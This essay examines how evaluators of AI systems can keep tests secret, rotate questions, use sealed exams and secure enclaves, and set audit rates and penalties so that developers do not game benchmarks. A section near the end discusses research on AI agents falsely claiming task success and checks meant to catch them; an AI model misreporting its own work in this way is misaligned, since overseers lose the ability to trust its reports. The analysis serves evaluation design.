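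When an examiner can test only some topics, either announcing them or keeping them secret can lead pupils to learn more, depending on how much they value a correct answer. Suppose the examiner can test 10 of 100 topics, and learning each topic takes a pupil 1 unit of effort. If a correct answer is worth 5 units to the pupil, a secret random draw makes learning each topic worth only 10% × 5 = 0.5, so the pupil learns nothing. Announcing the ten topics would get the pupil to learn those ten. If a correct answer is worth 20 units, learning each topic is worth 2 under a secret draw, so the pupil learns all 100, but would learn only ten if the topics were announced.

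Keeping the test's content secret works only if the reward is large enough, or the test broad enough, to make preparing for everything worthwhile for those being tested. If the test is short and the reward is weak, the evaluator does better to announce the few things it most wants done.

### Why a published test can't reward work outside itself

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study an AI evaluator with a further difficulty, which is that it doesn't know all the tasks that matter. Call the full set of tasks F, and give each task a weight μ for how often people need it. The evaluator knows some of these tasks, and the developer may know others. They then play a game:

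1. The evaluator publishes its scoring rule and its method of choosing tasks.
2. The developer builds the model that it expects to score best.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score. Society's benefit depends on how well the model does on all of F, weighted by μ.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer builds whatever model scores best on that list. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any published fixed test, there are circumstances in which this leads the developer to build the wrong model. They consider a second model that scores slightly lower on the list but is far better at a task missing from it. If the difference is big enough, society would prefer the second model, but the developer has no reason to build it. The proof doesn't show that such circumstances are common, and a fixed list may do well when work on the listed tasks also improves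 performance on the missing ones.

Suppose instead that the evaluator scores the model on one task, drawn at random from a secret list. The developer's best response is to maximise average performance over the tasks it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator has never heard of. It prepares for those only because it doesn't know they can't appear. In this setup, the benefit comes from hiding the list, and the random draw adds nothing by itself. A developer who knew the list and was indifferent to risk would prepare for a random draw from it just as it would for a published test of the whole list.

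The loss to society from the developer's choice is at most

4B × TV

B is the largest difference between any two possible models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true weights and the weights the developer expects. Suppose 50 per cent of customers' queries are about refunds, 30 per cent about deliveries and 20 per cent about complaints, and a firm expects a test with shares of 60, 30 and 10. Then TV is 0.1. If B is 50 points, the firm's system is at most 20 points worse for customers than the best one it could have built. Tightening one step of the proof halves this limit to 10 points. Since the loss cannot exceed B, the published bound is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

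### How developers learn the mix

In repeated rounds, the developer sees which tasks come up and adjusts. Truong and colleagues assume that it starts with correct beliefs about what society needs, and that these beliefs carry as much weight as |F| observations, where |F| is the number of tasks in F. After it has seen m tasks, its forecast is a weighted average, with a share m/(m + |F|) coming from the tasks it has seen and the rest from its original beliefs. TV can't be larger than that share, so the loss is at most

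4B × m/(m + |F|)

With 400 tasks in F, the share grows like this:

| Tasks shown per round | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 100 rounds | Rounds for which the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 133 |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 33 |
| 40 | 50% | 91% | 3 |

When a developer learns what kinds of task an evaluator uses, writing new questions of the same kinds doesn't help, as it would if only the answers to particular questions had leaked.

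The remedy is to correct the mix every round. The evaluator looks for a kind of task it has neglected, for instance through user complaints, and moves a fraction ρ of the test's weight to it. The original bias then fades. If ρ is 0.1, about half of it is left after seven rounds and a tenth after 22. The developer's observations also go out of date, so its useful knowledge never exceeds k/ρ tasks, where k is the number shown per round. With ρ still at 0.1 and four tasks shown per round, that knowledge levels off at 40 tasks, which keeps the share at 9 per cent indefinitely.

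Alignment doesn't return completely, because each correction gives more weight to the area around the latest gap. The remaining error disappears only if each correction is broad enough to resemble society's needs as a whole. In one of the paper's simulations, the theorem allowed for an error of about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means that the two mixes don't overlap at all. That is a weak guarantee, although the simulated results were better.

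### How many tasks to show each round

Showing more tasks makes the score more precise but teaches the developer more. Truong and colleagues add the two costs together:

σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

The first term is the variance of the average score on k tasks, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. The second is the developer's long-run share of knowledge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of tasks:

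k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

With |F| = 400, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, ρ|F| is 40 and k* is 20/5.82, or about 3.4.

| Tasks per round | Variance | Developer's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

Certifiers should not follow this advice literally, because a score based on three tasks has a standard error of 29 points out of 100, which makes a pass mark of 80 meaningless. The formula penalizes this noise only lightly because it squares the error in the score and then adds it to a loss that it hasn't squared. It also drops the factor 4B from the earlier bound. With scores from 0 to 1 and B equal to 1, restoring that factor lowers the optimum from 3.4 tasks to 1.6. If ρ|F| is below σ², the optimum is to use every available task, since the developer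 will learn the mix anyway.

Truong and colleagues tested their theory with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which drew on four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

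In a single round with a hidden task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. When the evaluator published a list of tasks instead, the developer focused on the evaluator's four skills, however long the list was. Over repeated rounds, misalignment kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the mix, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. When the evaluator did correct the mix, with ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, misalignment rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from showing many tasks and correcting slowly, a combination that Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

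The formula for k* did poorly. With σ at about 1.4 and ρ at 0.01, it gave about 10 tasks, when the best number in the simulation was 3. With ρ at 0.1, it gave about 12, when the best number was 34. Truong and colleagues call it a serviceable rule and point out that in the second case a wide range of choices did almost equally well. The formula is correct that an evaluator who corrects faster can show more tasks.

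The trade-off arises because the developer in this model sees every task the evaluator scores it on. An evaluator that could score a system on 100 tasks without showing the developer any of them would get a precise result and reveal far less about the mix.

### Do developers expect the right tasks?

The guarantees also depend on developers' beliefs. Truong and colleagues argue that developers tend to be well informed, and mention OpenAI's investment in the benchmarks FrontierMath and FrontierScience. But a company can know a lot about hard mathematics without knowing how often people need help with a benefits form in a minority language. Truong and colleagues also note that existing benchmarks lack linguistic and cultural diversity and rely too much on multiple choice. A developer will probably base its guess about a hidden test on the public ones, and that guess would have the same gaps.

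If 30 per cent of what people need lies in tasks the developer never expects to face, TV is at least 0.3, and the published bound is uninformative even in the first round. Truong and colleagues concede that their results depend on beliefs that are not always measurable.

Some evaluators can avoid the problem. The certifier could sample customer queries from the previous quarter, publish the share of each type, and promise to draw its test in the same proportions. A firm that learned this mix would learn what customers need, so only the questions would need to stay secret. Hiding the mix makes more sense for evaluators who can't observe what people need, or who have no tasks that test large parts of it.

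### Rotating, replacing and sealing the questions

The cheapest way to vary the questions is to build a test pool much larger than any one test. If a certifier draws 100 questions at random each quarter from a pool of 1,000, a firm that keeps its logs will have seen about a third of the pool after a year and two-thirds after ten quarters. If forty firms each get their own draw and share their logs, they will see 98 per cent of the pool in the first quarter. Giving all the firms the same draw on the same day prevents this, though an unusually hard draw then affects everyone.

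A large enough pool of questions doesn't need to be secret. Tuning a system to 100 known questions costs a firm 2, and improving it costs 6. If the cost of tuning rises in proportion to the pool, improving the system is cheaper than tuning it once the pool exceeds 300 questions. The cost may not rise this way for AI systems, since an automated process may tune a system to 1,000 questions about as easily as to 100.

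Replacing the questions makes old answers useless. LiveBench, a public benchmark for language models, updates its tasks every month using recent sources. Fresh questions can also expose earlier gaming. Cruz and Aji (2026) report in *LLM Olympiad* that the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13 per cent on new problems that researchers wrote to match a well-known set of school mathematics questions.

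Keeping an evaluation supplied with new tasks is difficult. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds every year. Checking new tasks and fitting them into the system took more effort than finding them. Replacing tasks every month may also leave the mix of kinds of tasks unchanged, so developers can still learn it.

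A private holdout lasts longer because developers never see the questions. But it doesn't stop them from publishing only the best of many entries, and outsiders can't inspect the questions to find out what a change in scores means.

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional sealed exam to deal with both problems. It would work like this:

1. Organisers publish the rules, including input formats, time limits and scoring methods, and invite people to contribute tasks. Contributors may not enter a model.
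2. A small committee seals the chosen tasks and publishes a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, so that anyone can later check that nobody altered it.
3. Developers commit to one version of their model before the exam.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software.
5. They publish the results, and then the tasks and the scoring code.

Unlike existing competitions with hidden answers, the proposal keeps even the types of task secret until the exam. Each company must commit to one version of its model, so it cannot enter 27 and publish the luckiest result. Nobody has yet tried the full design, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge its weaknesses. A handful of tasks may favour some models by chance. Developers who run models on their own servers could change them during the exam without the organisers noticing. An annual exam would also leave the certifier's customers relying on a result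 up to a year old.

### Testing without showing the developer the questions

When the evaluator tests a model through the developer's own servers, the developer receives every sealed question in readable form. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't verify that. The evaluator could avoid this problem by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over a valuable model.

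*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this using a *secure enclave*, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also produces a signed record of the software it is running. Both sides check that record, then send the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results, and the operator then shuts it down.

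In a pilot, the evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed, drawn from the reserve of the safety benchmark AILuminate. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. Encryption adds less than 5 per cent in computing overhead, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

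The pilot still required trust. Google owned the model, hosted the enclave and ran the service that verified the signed record, and half of the paper's authors work there. The evaluators accepted that some of Google's code was closed to inspection. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. The method is promising, but an evaluator that distrusts the developer should insist on a different host. Larger models will need many linked machines, which Trask and colleagues have yet to try.

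Even a perfect enclave hides only the questions. The results still leak some information, and developers will still act on them.

### When private tests mislead

A hidden test may also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. AI models played the developers, funders and regulator in one version, while those roles followed fixed rules in another. The researchers compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched.

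When the benchmarks changed from fully public to fully private, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of the 13 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap also widened on those three in all ten runs with AI players.

This happened because the public and private versions rewarded different skills. The clinical benchmark was mainly supposed to test knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at. If a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning, weights of 65 and 35 per cent give it an overall score of 67. Equal weights in the private version would raise that to 70, though the model would be no more useful to a doctor.

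When Dave and colleagues kept the private weights identical to the public ones, no benchmark moved consistently in either direction, so secrecy alone didn't produce this pattern. They had built the difference in weights into the simulation and don't know whether real private benchmarks have it. Whether a benchmark misled people also depended on which other benchmarks were in the market. In rule-based runs that began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened.

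The result points to a risk in hiding the weights, as Ederer's coin toss and Truong's hidden list both do. An evaluator that hides them should check its private scores against an outside measure, such as customer satisfaction, because nobody else can notice if the test has drifted.

### Secrecy and accountability

Secrecy can be unfair, as Manheim warns. A firm that loses its certificate because of questions it has never seen can't show that one of them was faulty. Secrecy can also conflict with legal duties of openness, and it becomes less effective as people work out from the rewards what the evaluator is measuring. Officials whose own performance depends on the results also have a reason to leak what is being tested.

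Public scrutiny also catches errors in test questions, which outsiders could not find if the test stayed permanently private. Cruz and Aji describe a popular mathematics benchmark whose faulty questions researchers corrected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

Bevan and Hood note that those who set targets have incentives to cheat, just as managers do, and that independent regulators can help, although the bodies involved in English health care had only limited independence. Despite this risk, they called for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency" in a 2004 article that Ederer and colleagues quote. They compared this to an unseen exam, where students who can't predict the questions are safest covering the whole syllabus.

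An evaluator, like an examiner, needs to keep a test secret only until it has been given. Students know the syllabus and the marking rules beforehand, and they can see the paper afterwards. An evaluator can likewise disclose its process in advance and the test afterwards. Cruz and Aji's sealed exam follows the same principle.

Before each quarter, the certifier could publish the types of query it will test, its scoring method and a list of possible weights. Once every firm had committed to a version of its system, the certifier would choose the weights by public lottery. Manheim recommends fixing the method of randomisation in advance because it removes the suspicion that officials picked the weights to favour a particular firm. The certifier would then release the questions with the results and hear appeals.

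If the certifier releases 100 questions every quarter, it has to write 400 new ones a year. It could instead publish a random tenth of them and show the rest to an independent reviewer. It would then need only 40 new questions a year, but firms would have to trust the reviewer. When losing a certificate could close a business, the certifier should release all the questions and pay for replacements.

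## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

The certifier could also keep its 100 known questions and make tuning to them unprofitable. It would audit some of the firms that pass, for example by testing their systems on fresh questions and reading their logs. It would then withdraw the certificate from any firm whose score came from gaming.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the certifier audits each passing firm with probability p, the *audit rate*. Let R be the gaming rent and L the *loss when caught*, which is the difference between the payoff from an undetected pass and the payoff after detection. A firm that games gains R compared with its best honest option, and with probability p it then loses L. On average it comes out ahead by R − pL, so gaming doesn't pay if

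p × L ≥ R

For the certifier's firms, R is 4, the 6 that improving costs minus the 2 that tuning costs. If a caught firm loses only the certificate, L is 10 and the audit rate must be at least 4/10, or 40 per cent. Harsher consequences reduce the number of audits:

| What happens to a caught firm | Loss when caught | Minimum audit rate | Audits a quarter, if all forty firms pass |
|---|---|---|---|
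| Loses the certificate | 10 | 40% | 16 |
| Loses the certificate and pays a fine of 10 | 20 | 20% | 8 |
| Loses the certificate and sits out the next two quarters | 18 | 22% | 9 |

In the last row, an excluded firm loses 8 because an honest firm nets 4 a quarter. A firm that plans to game again when it returns also loses 8, because gaming and honesty are worth the same at the minimum audit rate.

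The value of the certificate affects the choice between tuning and improving only when there are audits. Raising that value to 20 leaves the rent at 4 but doubles what a caught firm loses, so an audit rate of 20 per cent is enough without any fine.

These rates assume that audits always detect gaming. If an audit detects it with probability d, the condition becomes p × d × L ≥ R, so auditors who miss gaming in half the cases where it occurs need twice the audit rate. If the required rate is above 100 per cent, even auditing everyone won't deter gaming, and the certifier has to raise the penalty or improve its audits.

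The calculation also assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. A firm that dislikes risk will stop gaming at a lower audit rate, and a firm that likes risk will stop only at a higher one.

Finally, firms must know the audit rate, because they respond to the rate they expect. If a certifier audits 20 per cent of firms but they all expect 10 per cent, it pays for eight audits a quarter and all forty firms still game the metric.

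In practice the certifier will have to estimate the rent. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 5, the minimum audit rate with a loss of 20 is between 15 and 25 per cent. Choosing 25 per cent when 20 would have been enough adds two unnecessary audits a quarter, but any rate below the minimum leaves every firm gaming. It is therefore better to err on the high side, at least if audits rarely accuse honest firms.

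### Crime, loans and costly inspection

The condition applies an idea from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. In Becker's view, people turn to crime because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and no special theory of criminal motives is needed.

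This led Becker to ask how many offences a society should permit. Crime does harm, but fighting it takes resources, and the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics summarises his answer as the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss. For a certifier, that loss would include the harm from gaming and the cost of the audits.

Raising the audit rate by 10% deters a risk-neutral firm exactly as much as raising the loss when caught by 10%. But Becker says people with judicial experience commonly believe that the probability of conviction affects crime more than the severity of punishment does. If firms behave the same way, the certifier should rely more on frequent audits and less on large fines.

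The economist Robert Townsend began a related body of work, on *costly state verification*, in 1979. For example, a lender may have to pay for an inspection to learn how a borrower's business did. It has no reason to inspect a borrower who reports a good year and repays in full, because nobody gains by overstating what they can repay. It needs to inspect only when the report would let the borrower pay less. Similarly, the certifier needn't audit firms that fail its test.

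### When the evaluator can't commit to auditing

So far the certifier has announced an audit rate and kept to it. But once every firm is honest, the certifier's eight audits a quarter will find nothing, and it will be tempted to save money by cutting them. Firms that expect this will go back to gaming.

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the theory began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting and environmental protection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries to stop them diverting nuclear material to weapons. Ticket checks on trains have the same structure, since passengers know the inspector can't check everyone.

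Suppose an audit costs the certifier 1 unit, and exposing a gaming firm is worth 5 to its reputation. If no firms game, the certifier does best to skip the audits. If it skips them, every firm games, and then auditing pays. The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

- Firms are indifferent when p × L = R. With a fine of 10, that means an audit rate of 20 per cent.
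- The certifier is indifferent when the share of firms gaming, times 5, equals the audit's cost of 1. That means 20 per cent of firms are gaming.

The certifier therefore makes eight audits a quarter, the same number as with a binding promise, but about eight of the forty firms are gaming and it catches fewer than two of them. According to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, an inspector aims to deter violations and to detect quickly any that still occur. Without a binding promise, the certifier deters only some of the gaming and must try to detect the rest.

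Larger fines don't reduce the share of firms gaming the metric in this game. If the fine rises, firms become indifferent between gaming and not gaming at a lower audit rate, so the certifier audits less and the share stays at 20 per cent. It falls only if audits become cheaper or exposing a firm becomes more valuable to the certifier. If the certifier could keep the fine of 10, exposing a firm would be worth 15 to it and the share would fall to about 7 per cent, but the certifier would also profit from accusing innocent firms.

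Exposing gaming can also hurt the evaluator. Bevan and Hood suspected this was why ministers had little wish to audit the NHS's success stories. If the evaluator gains less from finding gaming than the audit costs, it never audits and everyone games.

An evaluator can commit to an audit rate by writing it into its contracts, holding a public draw to choose which firms to audit, or paying an outside auditor in advance for a fixed number of audits.

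### A price on each fakeable measure

Many evaluations combine several measures, and some are easier to fake than others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study an evaluator that chooses the weight on each measure and the probability of detecting a fake on it. They show that auditing a measure adds the expected penalty, p × L, to the applicant's cost of faking it. The applicant then reaches the threshold by the route with the lowest total cost.

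In the paper's running example, a lender scores applicants on income, a professional credential and self-reported assets. An applicant is one point short of acceptance and loses 2 if caught.

| Route to the missing point | Cost without audits | With 5% detection | With 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake the income figure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
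| Fake the asset figure | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes the asset figure when the detection rate is 5 per cent, but earns the credential when it is 40 per cent. The rent from faking is 0.4 on assets and 0.3 on income, so detection rates of 20 per cent on assets and 15 per cent on income are enough to deter it. The lender has to audit both measures, because an applicant audited only on assets would fake income instead.

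This makes it hard to divide a fixed number of audits among many measures, because blocking one of an applicant's two ways to cheat achieves nothing until the lender blocks the other. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. If the lender can instead buy any number of audits at a constant price, a fast method can find the rates that deter the most gaming for the money.

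The rent also depends on whether improving is worth its cost. Suppose improving would cost one of the certifier's firms 12, which is more than the certificate is worth. The firm's best honest option is to go without the certificate, which nets 0, so its rent is the full 8 that gaming brings. With a loss of 20, deterring this firm takes a 40 per cent audit rate, and the firm then drops out instead of improving.

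Most earlier work in this field, known as strategic classification, let the evaluator change only the scoring rule. The usual advice was to give a fakeable measure less weight or drop it, even if it was informative about honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show how much an evaluator can lose by doing this. Suppose 40 of 100 loan applicants are qualified and truthfully report the maximum on some measure, while the other 60 can easily fake it. The lender scores +1 for each qualified applicant it accepts and −1 for each unqualified one. Without audits, a lender that accepts everyone who reports the maximum accepts all 100 applicants and scores −20, so it does better to ignore the measure and lend to nobody, which scores 0. With free, accurate audits that deter faking, it accepts only the 40 qualified applicants and scores 40.

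The gain from auditing can't exceed the value of the information in the fakeable measures, so a measure that carries little information isn't worth auditing. The gain disappears if the measure has no upper limit, because the lender can then raise the threshold until only qualified applicants find it worth reaching. The certifier can't do this because its scores stop at 100.

Audits would let the certifier use better measures than test questions. For example, firms could report the share of customers' problems they solved, which is close to the true goal but easy to inflate. Suppose that inflating the share cost a firm 1, achieving it honestly cost 6, and a firm caught inflating it lost 20. The rent would then be 5, and the certifier could rely on the reports by auditing a quarter of the firms.

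This method of setting the audit rate and penalty depends on an audit being equally likely to detect a large fake and a small one. If large fakes are easier to detect, an applicant may do better by exaggerating a little on several measures. In the researchers' simulations, auditing was still worthwhile when large fakes were easier to detect, unless even those usually escaped detection.

### Why it can be best to leave some gaming

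A single audit rate doesn't deter every firm equally, because firms with valuable reputations lose more when caught. Suppose the rent is 4 for all forty firms, but their losses when caught are spread evenly between 10 and 40. An audit rate of p deters the firms whose loss is at least 4/p.

| Audit rate | Audits a quarter | Firms deterred | Firms still gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 40 |
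| 20% | 8 | 27 | 13 |
| 25% | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| 30% | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| 40% | 16 | 40 | 0 |

Raising the audit rate from 20 to 25 per cent takes two more audits and deters about five more firms, while raising it from 30 to 40 per cent takes four more audits and deters only about four more firms. If an audit costs twice the value of deterring one firm, the best rate is about 26 per cent, which leaves about seven firms gaming. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove more generally that the evaluator should deter the firms with the most to lose and tolerate gaming by the rest unless audits are very cheap.

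They conclude, correctly, that remaining gaming does not show that audits have failed. It does not show that the audit rate is correct either, because an evaluator that audits too little will also see some gaming. To judge whether the rate is correct, the certifier would have to estimate how many more firms a slightly higher rate would deter. The estimate can be rough. If the certifier's figure for the share of firms below any given loss is always within 10 percentage points of the true share, it loses at most 20 per cent of the value of deterring every firm.

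### False accusations

An audit can also wrongly flag an honest firm. Avenhaus and Krieger treat an inspection as a statistical test that can raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and they note that a false alarm often harms both sides.

Suppose the certifier audits a firm by giving it 100 fresh questions and comparing the result with its official score. The difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points even for an honest firm. Let f be the probability that an audit flags an honest firm. Honest firms then also expect to lose p × f × L, which makes honesty less attractive, and the deterrence condition becomes

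p × (d − f) × L ≥ R

With a loss of 20 and firms that gain 10 points by tuning, the choice of evidence standard matters a lot:

| Gap that counts as gaming | Gaming firms flagged | Honest firms flagged | Minimum audit rate | Honest firms accused each quarter, if all forty are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 81% | 19% | 32% | 2.4 |
| 10 points | 50% | 4% | 43% | 0.7 |

Under the stricter standard, auditors miss half the gaming in the firms they audit and need about four more audits a quarter. But the standard deters gaming just as well, and auditors accuse far fewer honest firms.

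More auditing can do harm because audits sometimes accuse honest applicants. In a numerical version of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simplest model, half the applicants are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, faking subtracts 0.4 and being caught subtracts 6. An audit flags an honest applicant 22 per cent as often as it catches a faker.

| Audit rate | What applicants do | Correct decisions |
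|---|---|---|
| None | All the unqualified fake and get in | 50% |
| Just under 10% | All the unqualified still fake | 54% |
| 10% | Faking stops | 99% |
| 50% | Nobody fakes, but audits reject more honest applicants | 94.5% |
| Above 76% | Honest applicants stop applying | 50% |

The best rate is the one that just deters faking, because more audits can only hurt honest people. The peak is sharp because all fakers in this model have the same rent and the same loss. When applicants differ, the evaluator should raise the rate only while the extra deterrence outweighs the harm from extra audits and false accusations, so some gaming will usually remain.

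### Rare audits with harsh penalties

Many combinations of audit rate and penalty deter gaming equally well. Suppose that 5 per cent of audits of honest firms wrongly find gaming. Ignoring the small adjustment this requires to the rates, the certifier could choose among the following:

| Fine | Loss when caught | Audit rate | Audits a quarter | Honest firms accused in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
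| None | 10 | 40% | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 8 | 16 |
| 90 | 100 | 4% | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The harshest option saves nine-tenths of the audit budget and accuses the fewest honest firms, so a certifier that looks only at its own costs and errors will prefer it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that any evaluator in their model that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses the harshest penalty available and the fewest audits that still deter gaming.

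A social planner, who also counts the harm to the falsely accused, prefers more audits and a milder penalty than a private firm does. Under Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula, with the values from one of their simulations, the planner would audit about 18 per cent of applicants and set the loss when caught at 4.8 times the value of acceptance. A private firm would audit about 11 per cent and set the loss at 8 times that value, the maximum allowed. If the gaming rent rises, the planner should audit more and keep the penalty the same.

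This disagreement depends on the assumption that harm grows faster than the penalty. In the certifier's table, honest firms lose a total of 320 over ten years under all three options. If a loss of 100 were exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10, the planner would also choose the cheapest option, which is the harshest. But a loss of 100 exceeds six years of an honest firm's profit from the certificate, and could close the firm. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for most penalties that matter, especially where nobody can compensate the accused afterwards. Very large fines are also less effective than their size suggests, because a firm can't lose more than it has.

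An evaluator that ignores false accusations may audit too little when it can set the penalty, but it may audit too much when the law fixes the penalty. In another of the simulations, where only the audit rate and the scoring rule could vary, welfare peaked at an audit rate of about 75 per cent, while the evaluator's own payoff peaked at about 80 per cent.

### When every suspicious report deserves the same chance

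The certifier also has to decide which firms to audit. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score reaches a threshold, where the score depends partly on what applicants report about themselves. The agency can make only a limited number of audits. An applicant caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fixed fine. The best policy turns out to be simple:

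1. Audit any report that can't be true.
2. Skip any applicant who would have reached the threshold even with the least favourable truth, since that applicant had no reason to lie.
3. Audit all the other reports above the threshold with equal probability.

Equal audit probabilities are best because every lie that reaches the threshold earns the same benefit. If the agency audited some lies less often, applicants would switch to those, and the agency should then move audits towards them until the rates are equal again.

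"Best" here means that the policy leaves the smallest incentive to lie, which may still be large. Suppose the agency can audit eight of forty suspicious reports and the fine equals the value of the benefit. A liar then has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, losing the benefit and paying the fine, so lying still yields 60 per cent of the benefit on average. The fine would have to be four times the benefit to remove the expected gain from lying.

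The second rule could save the certifier money. Suppose five of the forty firms fail and seven have already passed a separate test on fresh questions. That leaves 28 firms, so eight audits cover 29 per cent of them. A fine of 4 then deters gaming as well as a fine of 10 did when the eight audits were drawn from all forty.

Estornell and colleagues assume that lying takes no effort or expense, so everyone below the threshold gains equally from it. If gaming rents differ and the certifier can tell which firms have larger ones, perhaps from their past records, using the same rate for every firm wastes audits. With a loss of 20, deterring a firm with a rent of 6 requires a 30 per cent audit rate, while a firm with a rent of 2 requires only 10 per cent. With twenty firms of each kind, separate rates require eight audits a quarter, while a single rate that deters everyone requires twelve.

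When only a fixed number of top scorers receive the benefit, equal auditing is also only approximately best. A bigger lie has a better chance of winning, so lies are no longer equally valuable.

### Combining several checks

An audit can include several checks, such as testing a system on fresh questions, reading its logs and telephoning some of its customers. If one check catches a gaming firm with probability s₁, a second with probability s₂ and so on, and the checks are independent, the probability that at least one catches it is

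d = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

Three checks that each catch half of all gaming miss it with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one time in eight.

The certifier can deter gaming with fewer checks if it runs only one of the three on each firm it audits. With a loss of 20, one check per firm deters gaming at an audit rate of 40 per cent, which takes 16 checks a quarter. All three together deter it at 23 per cent, but that means three checks on each of about nine firms, or 27 in all, because the second and third checks partly repeat the work of the first. Combining them makes sense if starting an audit is itself expensive, or if the certifier already audits every firm and still can't deter gaming.

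Several checks can also protect honest firms if the certifier requires two of three to agree. If each check wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest firms, at least one of the three will flag 14 per cent of them, but two or more will flag only 0.7 per cent. Requiring two to agree still catches half of the gaming firms audited, the same share as a single check.

This arithmetic fails if the same trick can get past every check. Suppose a quarter of gaming methods escape all three checks, and each check catches two-thirds of the rest. Each check still catches half of all gaming, but together they miss 28 per cent of it, instead of the 12.5 per cent they would miss if they failed independently.

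In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) uses the formula in a plan for managing personal AI agents, which work for one user over long periods and report on their own success. Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false. According to Su's "gaming bound", this rate can't exceed the probability that a false claim escapes every check. With three checks that each catch half of the false claims, at most 12.5 per cent of claimed successes would be false.

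The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a false claim escapes detection one time in eight. That limits undetected false claims to 12.5 per cent of all claims, but it doesn't limit how many false claims agents make. Suppose all forty of the certifier's firms game and it runs all three checks on each. It catches 35 and certifies five. Those five are 12.5 per cent of the forty claims, as the formula predicts, but every certificate it awards is based on a false claim.

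Su assumes that the penalty at least cancels the gain from a false claim, but a penalty that only cancels the gain doesn't stop attempts. If the rent is 4 and a caught firm loses exactly 4, a firm that games breaks even when caught and gains 4 the one time in eight it isn't, so every firm should try. Under the deterrence condition, with d at 7/8 and every firm audited, the loss when caught must be at least 4 ÷ (7/8), or about 4.6. Just below that figure every firm games, and just above it none does, although the checks are equally good in both cases.

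Su's experiments don't support the bound. In the simulation, the gaming rate fell from 33.3 per cent under a fixed prompt to 11.5 per cent under the full system. But a separate formula sets how often the simulated agent attempts a false claim and makes attempts rarer as verification gets stronger, so deterrence is built into the simulation and can't be tested by it. In another experiment, with two real language models, at most 1.7 per cent of tasks in any condition ended in a false claim of success, so there was almost no gaming to deter.

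## Choosing when and whom to audit

An audit rate deters a firm only if the firm faces that risk when it decides whether to game the metric. Suppose the certifier audits eight of its forty firms each quarter but names the eight in advance. The average rate is still 20 per cent, but the eight named firms are certain to be audited and the other 32 know they won't be, so audits that could have deterred all forty firms deter only eight.

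In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee describe a laboratory experiment in which students earned money at a task and chose how much of it to report to a tax agency. Students who were told they would certainly be audited reported more of their income. The others could work out that they would not be audited and reported less, and overall compliance fell. More thorough audits affected only students who expected to be audited.

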